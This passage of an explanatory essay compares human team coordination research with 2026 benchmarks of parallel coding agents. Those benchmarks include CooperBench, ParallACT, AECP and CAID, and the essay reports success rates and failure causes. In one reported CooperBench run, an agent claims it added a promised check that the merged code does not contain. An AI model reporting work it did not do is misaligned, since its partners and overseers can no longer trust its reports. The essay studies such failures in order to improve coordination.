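The people who needed to coordinate also kept changing. In some months, more than 30 percent of an average engineer's coordination needs were new. Of the new needs that crossed team boundaries, 18 percent in the storage project and 15 percent in the car project linked people who hadn't needed to coordinate in the previous three months. Over time, fewer of the pairs who needed to coordinate belonged to the same team, so the original division into teams fitted the work less and less well. Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb's *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006) found that the most productive developers adapted by changing how they used electronic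 communication.

### Why the news arrives late

Teams agree on an interface before doing the work that would teach them what it should contain. The developers in Britain and Germany often based their refinements on what they learned while designing their components, and Herbsleb and Grinter doubted that anyone could eliminate the need for such refinements. An energy worker who discovers partway through that 200 electric buses aren't enough is in the same position.

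Anyone who discovers that an interface has to change must tell the people who rely on it, but may not know who they are if the teams have stopped talking. The other teams then keep building to the old version, perhaps testing against a simulator or dummy that matches it, and learn of the change at integration, when they have more code to rewrite. A good interface can lengthen this delay because it lets teams work for months without noticing a problem. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite research in which modular designs led teams to assume they were more independent than they were.

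An interface can therefore replace much of the routine communication between teams, but not the conversations in which they learn that the interface is wrong. In Herbsleb's experience, detailed specifications sometimes reduced the need for explicit coordination, "but not always".

### Where teams did work apart

Stable interfaces let people work separately on a large scale. Herbsleb and Grinter recommended dividing work between sites when the product is well understood and its interfaces are unlikely to change. Grinter and colleagues found that some Lucent organisations with long-established products and experienced staff managed this well. When they could predict which site would have to do what, distance made little difference, though unexpected events were still very disruptive.

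The developers of the open-source Apache web server worked in different places without the usual plans, specifications or managers, yet produced very good software. According to Herbsleb, a core group of about a dozen people wrote most of the new features and coordinated informally. Far more people reported and fixed bugs, which required much less coordination. Mozilla, a larger project, had a bigger core group and relied more on formal rules, including code ownership and compulsory reviews. Apache shows how much people can do separately when their tasks have few dependencies, but the developers who did the project's most interdependent work kept talking to each other.

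The field studies may also exaggerate the trouble. Herbsleb and Grinter chose to study integration because early interviewees had named it as a source of difficulty. The British site was new, the German site had never worked on a product split between sites, and many developers were working in a second language. The company that de Souza and colleagues studied had only recently begun building reusable components and had no formal process for managing APIs. Interviews about problems also tend to miss interfaces that worked, because people have little reason to mention them. None of these studies counted how many interfaces worked without further discussion.

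The car project is harder to dismiss on these grounds. It had a mature product and well-defined procedures, yet its engineers faced more new coordination needs each month than the engineers on the newer storage system. However, Cataldo and Herbsleb inferred these needs from files that had changed together, so in some cases the existing interface may have been enough and the engineers may have had nothing to discuss.

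## What fails when coding agents work in parallel

Researchers who study coding agents can compare divided work with undivided work. They give a whole task to one agent, the single-agent baseline, then divide the same task between two agents and run the same tests on both results. Cataldo and Herbsleb couldn't rerun the car project with one engineer doing everything, so nobody knows how much of its trouble came from dividing the work.

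### Two features in the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task is to add two new features to the same starting code. The features are small, changing 52 lines on average, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure that both features could coexist. But the features involve overlapping code, and the researchers' separate solutions conflict in 77 percent of the tasks.

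When two agents share a task, each sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. They can send each other messages at any time. Afterwards, a program merges the two patches, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation. It then runs the tests for both features. In the baseline, one agent adds both features.

| Model | Success with one agent | Success with two agents |
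|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 6% | 5% |

The two strongest models had over 40 percent fewer successes when the work was divided. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, so the difficulty of the features doesn't fully explain the drop. The work could be divided successfully, since pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while the agents solved three in ten.

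On a set of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If two features both succeed 68.6 percent of the time and the outcomes are independent, each succeeds about 83 percent of the time, and all four would succeed 47 percent of the time, well above the 30.0 percent observed.

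### Agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, with almost no effect on success. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded 27.9 percent of the time whether or not they could communicate. Messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models, however. Conflicts occurred in 29 percent of the runs that began with a message about plans and in 52 percent of the other runs. Agents that avoided conflicts mentioned more line numbers and file names.

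Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. Their example comes from Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. Jinja has a filter that can group a list of users by city. One agent had to add a `case_sensitive` option, which determines whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values. It had to be off by default, to match another filter in the library. The other agent had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups.

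Both options belong in the same few lines of code, so the agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options in its own patch. It reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. The first agent had mentioned the correct setting, but the second never confirmed it. Neither noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues think that one message giving the exact default would have prevented this. The default is part of the interface, like the price basis in the bus question, and the agents overlooked it despite discussing the interface at length.

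Other failures had less to do with missing information. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a cause:

- In 21 runs (42 percent), one agent had clearly described its work, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. They call this a failure of expectation.
- In 16 (32 percent), an agent didn't do what it had promised, which is a failure of commitment.
- In 13 (26 percent), the agents failed to communicate. For example, one asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

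These labels depend on the readers' judgement, and 50 runs is a small sample. But in most of the runs, an agent had stated its plan or made a promise, and a written contract with the same content might not have helped. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner couldn't have found out, because the two were working in separate copies of the code. The Mars Climate Orbiter project had the same weakness, since its specification was right but nobody compared the data with it.

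Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact first line of a function, including its inputs and defaults, into their messages and test the combined code before calling it safe. Hao Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that could write English to coordinate closely. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the team found that the agents' fluency often hid failures, and thinks agents will need training in collaboration as well as better prompts.

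### Newer models, and a lead who combines the work

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both 2025 models. In May 2026, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. This time, two equal partners could fetch each other's code through the version-control program Git. In another arrangement, each agent still built one feature, but a lead agent then added its partner's work to its own and tested the result.

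| Arrangement | Success | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal partners | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a partner | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The gap between one agent and two equal partners had shrunk from about 20 percentage points to 5. The model may not explain all of the change, since the tools had changed too. Access to each other's code also caused a new failure. In 32 percent of the pairs, the agents submitted identical patches because they had copied from each other until only one feature was left.

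The team with a lead did better than the single agent but took longer, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after its partner finished. The shared notes seem to have helped. In a smaller test, the team solved 31 of 50 tasks with all its tools, but only 15 of 46 without a shared scratchpad and 20 of 48 without a shared task list. Combining the work was still the weak point. In 87 percent of the team's failures, the combined code was so broken that no tests ran.

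Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken. If nobody can solve those pairs, the success rates above are too low for both one agent and two, but the ratio between them stays the same. They also built Relic, a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules, such as requiring a review of every interface change. On 47 pairs where they could compare the two approaches using the same model, Relic solved 28 and a single agent solved 26, a difference too small to mean much.

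In another of their experiments, new agents joined a project for which earlier agents had left rules. The new agents scored 25.4 percent for correct behaviour without the rules, 34.6 percent when they could read them, and 41.2 percent when the software that assigned and checked their work also applied the rules.

The benefit of a team also depends on the model. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles instead of separate features, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.8 percent of tasks with a team and 35.6 percent alone. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from a team, while GPT-5.4 Mini lost about 4.

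### Requests from people who haven't met

The agents in CooperBench know that they have a partner, but in a large company, two developers may each send an agent to work on the same code without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 pairs of requests, of two kinds.

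In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests require changes to the same code, and correct solutions written separately don't work when merged. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing computers, that checks whether text is a valid name. One request is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True", and the other is to add an option to accept names joined by dots, such as "foo.bar". In the experiment, one agent rewrote the function and the other added the option to the old version. Each patch passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets. The name "contradictory" is slightly misleading, because an agent that saw both requests wrote a single function that satisfied them.

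In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of work depend on each other. For example, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that calls this function and treats the result as a dictionary (a set of labelled values). The edits merge without conflicts, but the program fails. Mediratta and colleagues kept a complementary pair only if their own two solutions passed the final test together and neither passed it alone.

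They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They tried up to three ways of merging the patches and counted a success if any merge worked.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| One agent sees both requests and gives each to a sub-agent | 58% | 77% |
| The second agent starts from the first one's finished code | 54% | 77% |
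| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once, and each knows the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can leave messages in a shared file | 20% | 63% |
| Both work at once, with messages and a copy of the other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and agent software showed the same pattern on all 155 pairs. Their average success rate fell from 60 to 19 percent on contradictory tasks and from 72 to 53 percent on complementary ones.

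Two agents that were unaware of each other passed only 38 percent of the contradictory pairs of requests, even when each could run the tests for its own request. A single agent with both sets of tests passed 98 percent, so the agents' ability to do their own halves wasn't the main problem. A supervisor who tested and approved each half separately would often have approved two halves that didn't fit together.

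### What the other request is worth

Telling an agent that someone else was also working made no significant difference. Success on complementary tasks rose from 57 to 60 percent, which is one extra success in 35. Messages helped a little more. The best of four messaging arrangements reached 32 percent success on contradictory tasks and 77 percent on complementary ones.

Adding the text of the other request made a much larger difference on contradictory tasks. This is about the simplest thing a decomposer could do, since the text already exists. In the bus question, the decomposer would show the Branch B worker the subquestion about purchase costs. The worker might then realise that somebody will subtract one figure from the other, and ask which prices to use.

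However, agents that had both requests also changed how they divided the work. In 85 percent of their conversations about contradictory tasks, they decided who would own the disputed code, and runs where they did so passed more often (61 percent against 29). In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew, so part of the improvement came from no longer dividing the work. On contradictory tasks, agents that had both requests cost 2.74 times as much as a single agent, in tokens weighted by price.

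Letting the second agent start from the first one's finished code cost only 1.18 times as much and worked nearly as well. The second agent can read what the first one did instead of having to predict it. But it has to wait for the first to finish, and a hundred agents working in turn would lose all the speed that people hope to gain from parallel work.

More information about the first agent's work could even do harm. In some runs, the second agent could see the history of earlier edits as well as the code. Agents with this history deleted at least half of what the previous agent had just added in 30 percent of hand-offs, compared with 15 percent for agents without it. Their transcripts suggest that they often mistook the other agent's edits for a failed attempt at their own task. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. This may support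 Parnas's view that programmers should not see each other's code, though agents working that way would still need to know what the code was for.

### What the merge program can't see

In 58 percent of the failures on contradictory tasks, both patches passed their own tests but no combination of them passed. Nearly all of these failures produced a merge conflict, so they were at least visible. In 53 percent of the failures on complementary tasks, the patches merged without a conflict but disagreed about a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data. A more exact interface contract might have prevented these integration failures. By contrast, 92 percent of the single agent's failures were ordinary mistakes in its own code.

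Judging by their messages, the agents usually noticed what they shared. Unlike the vague messages in CooperBench, 88 percent of the conversations about contradictory tasks and 76 percent of those about complementary tasks dealt with the right piece of code. Well over half reached a concrete agreement about names, inputs or who would edit what. But agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. By the time an agent learned which name its partner had chosen, it had often written code that used another.

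Some agents reached a sound agreement in time and still failed. In a few cases, each agent left the merging to the other, or one reordered some lines or changed the style of quotation marks and caused a conflict unrelated to the design.

Mediratta and colleagues selected ParallACT's tasks for needing coordination, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show how often parallel work fails in practice. CooperBench has the same limitation. To see what happens on tasks that weren't chosen for their conflicts, we need to look at agents that decide for themselves what to divide.

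### Agents that divide their own work

Several coding agents can now create sub-agents while they work. The main agent decides whether and how to divide the task, writes instructions for the sub-agents, and combines their results.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested this feature in three coding agents: Kimi Code running Kimi K3, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Codex running GPT-5.4. They ran each agent on 354 tasks with the feature on and off, for a total of 2,124 runs costing about $20,800. One hundred tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where each task is to fix one problem in an existing program. The rest were longer, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation. The longest, from the LoopsBench benchmark, require a series of changes to a large body of code.

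| Tasks fully solved | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, without sub-agents | 71% | 83% | 77% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with sub-agents | 71% | 59% | 59% |
| LoopsBench, without sub-agents | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| LoopsBench, with sub-agents | 25% | 21% | 25% |

Sub-agents made no difference to Codex's results on the short tasks and badly hurt those of the other two agents. They helped somewhat on the longest tasks, but the LoopsBench sample has only 28 tasks, and Claude Code's improvement was from two successes to six. Across all tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 11.9 percentage points to a gain of 2.3. Runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, depending on the agent, and usually took longer.

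The gains came when the main agent made good use of the sub-agents' work. In one task, eight sub-agents handled supporting files and checks while Kimi Code's main agent wrote the central algorithm, which cut the time from about 12 minutes to 8. In another, a sub-agent found a mathematical condition that the solution had to meet, in time for the main agent to correct its work. In a third, the main agent and a sub-agent wrote competing versions of the same program, and the main agent combined the best parts. The last two cases resemble getting a second opinion and making a second attempt more than dividing a task into modules.

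A sensible division with a shared interface could still fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. The main agent wrote the common code first, and after 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 seqtk commands to 20 sub-agents, each with its own files and a description of the shared interface. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had two hours. Two sub-agents reported back before the 40 minutes ran out. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

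### Five missing contracts among 804 problems

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with the feature on and labelled problems in how agents divided and coordinated the work. They counted 804 problems in 650 of the runs.

| Area | Instances | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shared files and merging | 267 (33.2%) | Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating (213) |
| Managing the sub-agents | 233 (29.0%) | Work started, ended or arrived at the wrong time (166) |
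| Dividing the task | 229 (28.5%) | The main agent created too many sub-agents or gave them too much to do (166) |
| Passing on context | 75 (9.3%) | A replacement sub-agent repeated earlier work without its findings (25) |

Only five instances (0.6 percent) involved a missing interface contract. In one, Kimi Code was rebuilding a Python library for handling files. One sub-agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the function with the tests.

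This result doesn't necessarily conflict with ParallACT, where mismatches of this sort accounted for 53 percent of the complementary failures. The two percentages measure different things. Mediratta and colleagues looked only at runs that failed a test of the combined code, and asked why. Li and colleagues counted every coordination problem, including those that an agent repaired and those in runs that passed all their tests. Many of their categories, such as sub-agents that ran out of time, concern managing a large group and hardly apply to two agents with one request each.

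The main agent probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. It knows the whole task, so it can define a shared interface before the work begins, as it did for seqtk, and repair mismatches afterwards. ParallACT offers some support for this. When one Claude Opus 4.8 agent saw both requests and gave each to a sub-agent, success on contradictory tasks was 58 percent, compared with 16 percent for two agents unaware of each other. The open-weight models gained less from this arrangement, averaging 46 percent with a main agent and sub-agents, compared with 60 percent when one agent did everything.

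The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Mediratta and colleagues divided the work between two agents exactly where the halves had to agree, and kept only pairs for which this was true. A main agent can divide a task somewhere easier, or not divide it at all. The commands of seqtk, for instance, are mostly independent apart from the common code. Xia and colleagues' results with STALE varied even more widely for a similar reason. Interference occurred in almost all the runs they designed to cause it and almost none of the others.

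Li and colleagues use "interface contract" narrowly, for an agreement about how components interact. They have separate categories for sub-agents that didn't receive all the requirements for their work, with 23 instances, and for unwanted changes to shared files. A contract in the wider sense would also cover who may write to which file. In one run, Codex's main agent had written and built a program when a sub-agent replaced one of the program's files with a version organised differently. A rule that only the main agent may change that file would address the problem, provided the sub-agent followed it. In this wider sense, missing or broken contracts could account for far more than 0.6 percent of the problems, but the published categories don't show how many of the 213 unwanted changes happened because nobody had made a rule.

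Shared files may also have reduced the number of interface mismatches. Many of the sub-agents worked in one folder, where they could overwrite each other's files but could also open them to see which names the others had used. Agents with separate copies can't do either until the merge. Similarly, workers who answer subquestions in separate contexts can't damage each other's answers, but they also can't check which prices the others assumed.

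## Whether fuller specifications prevent integration failures

If separately written halves often clash over a name or a data format, the obvious remedy is a more detailed contract. Several experiments from 2026 test how well this works, using contracts that range from bare lists of function names to mathematical statements that a computer can check.

### Lists and dictionaries

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) varied how detailed the specifications were. Each of the 51 tasks was to write a Python class. A class combines data with the functions that use it, and a short piece of code called the constructor sets up the data. Two agents, both running Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work, and a program joined the halves. To make disagreement likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries.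 For comparison, a single agent without either instruction wrote the whole class.

One of the classes keeps students' marks. In its fullest description, the function that records a mark comes with the name of the dictionary to put it in and an example of what that dictionary should contain afterwards. The barest description gives only the function's name and inputs:

```
def add_course_score(self, name, course, score):
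```

Given only this information, one agent created lists of students, courses and scores, and the other created dictionaries. The combined class failed all 31 tests.

The table shows the average share of tests passed at four levels of detail.

| What the agents received | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
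| Simplified descriptions that don't name the data structures | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Going from the barest description to the fullest raised the pair's score by 34 points and the single agent's by 33. The gap between them stayed at roughly 30 to 35 points throughout, although the pair's score rose from 44 percent of the single agent's to 66 percent. Most of the extra detail therefore supplied knowledge of the task that any agent would need, with or without a partner. When Chacón Sartori repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the gap ranged from about 25 to 39 points.

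### What dividing the work cost

This comparison is tilted against the pair, because only the single agent could see the constructor, which shows whether the data belong in a list or a dictionary. Chacón Sartori therefore ran another experiment on 50 classes, showing the constructor to everyone in some runs and to no one in others. These are averages over the four levels of detail:

| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
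|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% |

Hiding the constructor lowered the single agent's score by about 11 points and the pair's by about 15. Chacón Sartori attributes this to missing information. Using two agents instead of one lowered the score by about 16 points when they could see the constructor and 20 when they couldn't, which Chacón Sartori calls the "coordination cost". With the fullest descriptions and a visible constructor, one agent scored 88.4 percent and two scored 70.8, a gap of almost 18 points even though both agents in the pair had the same description as the single one.

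Those 18 points aren't a reliable measure of what is lost by dividing work in general, because the two agents still had conflicting instructions about lists and dictionaries and the single agent had none. An agent told to keep a constructor that creates a dictionary, and also to store its data in lists, can't fully obey both instructions. Chacón Sartori argues that the gap isn't an artefact of these instructions because it persisted when both agents saw the constructor, but those runs included the same instructions. The pair also ran at a setting that makes a model's output more random. Two agents without opposing instructions would have been a better test of coordination, but the experiment didn't include such a pair.

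The student marks example raises another doubt. The bare description lists a student's name, grade and major as the inputs for adding a student, but the agent's published code takes an ID number and a name. That function would fail its tests regardless of what the agents decided about lists.

Showing the agents the constructor had a clearer effect. An automatic detector, which compares the structure of the two halves without running them, found an average of 1.3 conflicts per class when the agents couldn't see the constructor and 0.6 when they could. With the constructor visible, the average stayed at 0.6 however sparse the rest of the description was. In the main experiment, where the agents never saw the constructor, replacing the barest descriptions with the fullest only reduced conflicts from 1.6 to 1.0. The few lines of the constructor, which settled the shared decision, did more to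 prevent conflicts than much longer descriptions of each function.

### A merging agent that may have started again

Chacón Sartori also tried to repair the conflicts in the agents' code. On 53 classes, the two agents worked from names and inputs only, and a third agent merged their code. Some merging agents received the full description, and some received the detector's report of the conflicts.

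| What the merging agent received, besides the two halves | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, plus the conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full description | 88.9% |
| Full description, plus the conflict report | 82.3% |

Chacón Sartori concludes that a full specification is enough to recover from failed integration. But one agent that wrote these classes alone from the full description scored 88.3 percent, and in the main experiment one agent with only names and inputs scored 55.8. The merging agent's results are close to a lone agent's in both cases, which is what we would expect if it largely ignored the halves and wrote the class again. It had good reason to, since simply joining the halves passed no tests at all. (The same kind of joining had passed 24.6 percent in the main experiment, and Chacón Sartori doesn't explain the difference.)

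Nobody measured how much of the original code survived. If little did, three agents did work that one could have done. The result is a good reason to give the full specification to whoever combines the parts, but it is weak evidence that a specification lets people or agents work separately, because the merging agent could see everything.

The conflict report failed because it recorded that one agent had used lists and the other dictionaries, but not which was right. When merging the class for students' marks, an agent with only names and inputs passed 14 of the 31 tests without the report and 2 with it. The messages in STALE, which prevented most failures, described exactly what the other worker had changed.

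### Contracts that software enforces

An agent can also have a good contract and not follow it, as happened often in CooperBench. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, address this by giving part of the coordination to the harness, the software that carries out agents' commands and controls what they can do. A leader agent divides a program into modules and assigns them to three workers in a shared workspace. The workers can't send each other messages. They record what their modules will offer in contracts, which the harness uses in three ways:

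1. It turns each contract into a stub, a file that contains the promised functions and their inputs but no working code. Other workers can write code that refers to these functions at once. If anyone runs an unfinished function, the program stops with an error.
2. When a worker submits a module, the harness compares the code with the contract and rejects it if there is a provable mismatch. For instance, the contract may promise a list called `errors` where the code has one called `_problems`. The worker must then correct the code or revise the contract.
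3. Workers register which functions they rely on. If one of these changes, the harness notifies them and won't let them finish until they have read the new version.

The stubs resemble the dummy APIs that de Souza and colleagues saw at a software company, except that an unfinished stub can't be mistaken for a working part. The notices address another problem at that company, where teams changed an interface without knowing who used it. The harness also stores useful discoveries, such as the fact that a function returns nothing when a user doesn't exist, and shows them to any worker who opens the relevant file.

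Xue and colleagues compared AECP with a single agent and with a team that had the same leader, plan and number of workers but used ordinary messages. They tested five models on three benchmarks, in which agents build a Python library from a written description. Each score is the share of hidden tests passed.

| | One agent | Team with messages | AECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 combinations | 47% | 41% | 52% |
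| Claude Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo | 65% | 51% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Doc2Repo | 71% | 52% | 70% |

On average, AECP scored 28 percent higher than the team with messages and took 16.5 percent less time. It scored 11 percent higher than one agent but used 46 percent more tokens. With Claude Opus 4.8, this advantage was 3 points on one benchmark and disappeared on another.

AECP's advantage also disappeared on easy tasks. In a single run with the older Claude Opus 4.6, one agent did best on the 26 easy tasks in NL2Repo and slightly better than AECP on the 46 medium ones, while AECP did best on the 32 hard ones. When Xue and colleagues let an Opus 4.8 leader choose the number of workers, it chose just one for 39 of the 104 tasks, including all the easy ones. The average time fell by 19 percent and the score didn't change, which suggests that many tasks are still better done without a team, even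 though a good contract system improves how teams perform.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the contracts, because AECP also shares discoveries. Xue and colleagues separated the two effects only for token use. Their baseline was a team whose members worked in separate copies of the code while a manager combined the results. A shared workspace and shared discoveries reduced the team's token use by 25.5 percent, and adding contracts reduced the remaining use by 13.2 percent.

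### How often the contracts broke or changed

AECP's records cover Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo. In 54 percent of the tasks, the harness found at least one submission that violated a contract. In 62 percent, a worker revised an interface after another worker had registered a dependency on it.

So in most tasks, keeping the original interfaces would have meant keeping something a worker had found reason to change. The system's designers seem to have expected this, because they instruct the leader to record most functions by name and kind only and not to guess their inputs. If the leader is unsure what form shared data should take, it should note that the modules share data and leave the form open. The workers then fill in the details as they learn them, much as Herbsleb and Grinter's developers in Britain and Germany did, except that here the system notifies the other side.

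The violations would have been harder to find without an automatic check, but that check compares only names, the order of inputs, and types where the code makes them clear. It doesn't run the code or compare default values, so the two CooperBench agents who disagreed about whether `case_sensitive` was on by default would both have passed. A figure for fuel savings would also pass whether or not it included inflation, because it is a number either way. The harness can make a worker read a revised contract, but the worker still has to understand it and change the code that relied on the old one.

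### Contracts as lists of things to do

A contract can help for reasons that have little to do with interfaces. In *Contract-Coding* (Lin, Zhao and Shi, 2026), agents wrote computer games from short, vague requests. They first agreed on a document that covered the requirements, the files and the functions in each file, and then wrote the files in parallel. Without this document, the success rate fell from 100 to 65 percent for a plane combat game and from 100 to 85 percent for Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game.

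Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to forgotten work. Without the document, only 82 percent of the required pieces existed at the end. The document helped, but an ordinary checklist might have provided much of the same benefit.

They also describe a failure that a checklist would not have caught. One agent wrote the code that decides whether a bullet has hit a plane, and assumed that every plane had a width and a height. Another wrote the planes exactly as the contract specified, with a position and a level of health but no size. Neither agent had broken the contract. A reviewing agent found the omission by comparing the two finished files, decided that the contract was at fault, and added the missing dimensions.

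*CodeTeam* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a more formal contract on a harder set of tasks. The contract specifies who owns each file, what each module offers and which modules may depend on which, in a form that software can check. On 104 library-building tasks, the paper's system passed an average of 48.2 percent of the tests, compared with 43.3 percent for CodeS, an earlier system that works from a sketch of the program. The paper's system had no clear advantage over the strongest of the other systems tested, and none of the systems completed a single library.

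Wang and colleagues removed parts of CodeTeam one at a time and found that the contract improved the program's structure. Giving agents current summaries of each other's interfaces and repairing the faults that tests revealed did more than the contract to get the code to run and pass tests. Like AECP's revisions, this suggests that a contract helps more when someone keeps it up to date during the work.

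### Arranging the work so that less needs specifying

Instead of describing a part more fully to the people who depend on it, a manager can have them wait until the part exists. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built a system called CAID on this principle. A manager agent draws a graph of which pieces of work depend on which. At any stage *t*, a piece of work *v* is ready if all the pieces it depends on are finished and merged:

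Ready_t(*v*) ⟺ *u* ∈ *C*_t for every *u* on which *v* depends

Here *C*_t is the set of pieces merged by that stage. If a bus calculator has one file that looks up prices and another that prints a report from them, no one starts the report file until the price file is in place. The report file's author can then read and run the actual price code. If several files depend on each other in a circle, the manager gives them all to one worker. Workers who aren't waiting for other files can work in parallel, each in a separate copy of the code, and they run tests before submitting.

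With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID raised the average score from a single agent's 57.2 percent to 63.3 percent on reproducing research papers, and from 53.1 to 59.1 percent on writing Python libraries. With MiniMax 2.5, a weaker model, the score on the papers rose from 10.5 to 36.1 percent. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, CAID cost twice as much as a single agent on the papers and four times as much on the libraries, and it took longer on both. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, a team that followed CAID's design averaged 48 percent, barely above the single agent's 47 percent.

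On the libraries, four workers did better than two, but eight did worse, partly because the manager had divided the work too finely, which left more of it to reconcile.

The manager also has to recognise which pieces matter. In minitorch, one of the libraries, many tests depend on the file `autodiff.py`. The result passed 8.7 percent of the tests in a run where the manager never assigned that file, and 34.3 percent in a run where it did. A single agent working alone passed 17.4 percent.

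Testing before each merge helps only if someone checks the right output. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code's main agent combined modules from four sub-agents. It checked the program's normal output but ignored the error messages, although it had information that the new version simplified them.

### Planning around a change

In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) divides and orders the tasks before any agent starts. Each task lists the files it will change and the contracts it relies on. A planning program ensures that agents working at the same time have different files, and that a change to a contract is merged before the work that uses it. If the lists are accurate and the tasks have no circular dependencies, two agents never edit the same file at once.

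In Muku's main test, one agent changes how a program stores invoices, replacing the field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, in cents. Another agent, working from the old version, writes a function that adds up invoices. The two patches merge cleanly, but the function reads a field that no longer exists.

With Claude Opus 4.8, the merged program worked in all 15 runs with the plan. It worked in none of the 15 runs without coordination, and in none of the 15 in which the second agent received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it worked in three of five runs with the plan and in none without it.

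This doesn't show that ordering the merges solved the problem, because the plan also told the second agent the new field's name and unit. Muku acknowledges that the test doesn't separate the effects of timing, exact information and merge order. The information probably mattered most, since the agent could hardly have written correct code without knowing about `amountCents`. The vague warning failed, which fits ParallACT's finding that agents gain little from just knowing that someone else is working.

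Muku also wrote the lists of files and contracts by hand. A planner can keep two tasks apart only if someone has declared what connects them, and some connections wouldn't occur to anyone writing the list. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, `/tmp/t1`, to set up their own tests. The folder wasn't part of the program, so the sub-agents could have interfered with each other even if their source files had been separate.

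### Statements that a computer can check

Mathematics offers something much closer to a complete contract. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs, and its software checks every step. This example has two theorems about even numbers:

```
theorem two_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry

theorem three_evens (a b c : ℕ)
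    (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) (hc : Even c) :
    Even (a + b + c) :=
  two_evens (a + b) c (two_evens a b ha hb) hc
```

The upper theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even. Nobody has proved it yet, so `sorry` stands in for the proof. Another worker can already use it to prove the lower theorem, about three numbers. The proof applies `two_evens` to *a* and *b* to show that *a* + *b* is even, then applies it again to *a* + *b* and *c*. Lean accepts this proof immediately. It warns about the upper theorem but not the lower one, though anyone can use Lean to check whether the lower theorem depends on something unproved. When somebody replaces `sorry` with a proof, the lower theorem needs no changes.

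In Meyer's terms, "*a* and *b* are even" is the precondition and "*a* + *b* is even" is the postcondition. The statement contains everything the other worker may rely on. Lean can also check that the parts together imply the whole before anyone has proved the parts. Under the assume-guarantee rules, somebody had to verify this separately. Reservoir's *unsorry* describes a project that uses placeholders for missing proofs as a queue of jobs. Agents from several companies each take an unproved statement, try to prove it and submit the result for Lean to check.

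Proofs are also hidden more fully than code usually is, because Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. No one can come to depend on how a colleague proved something, so Hyrum's law has no equivalent for proofs.

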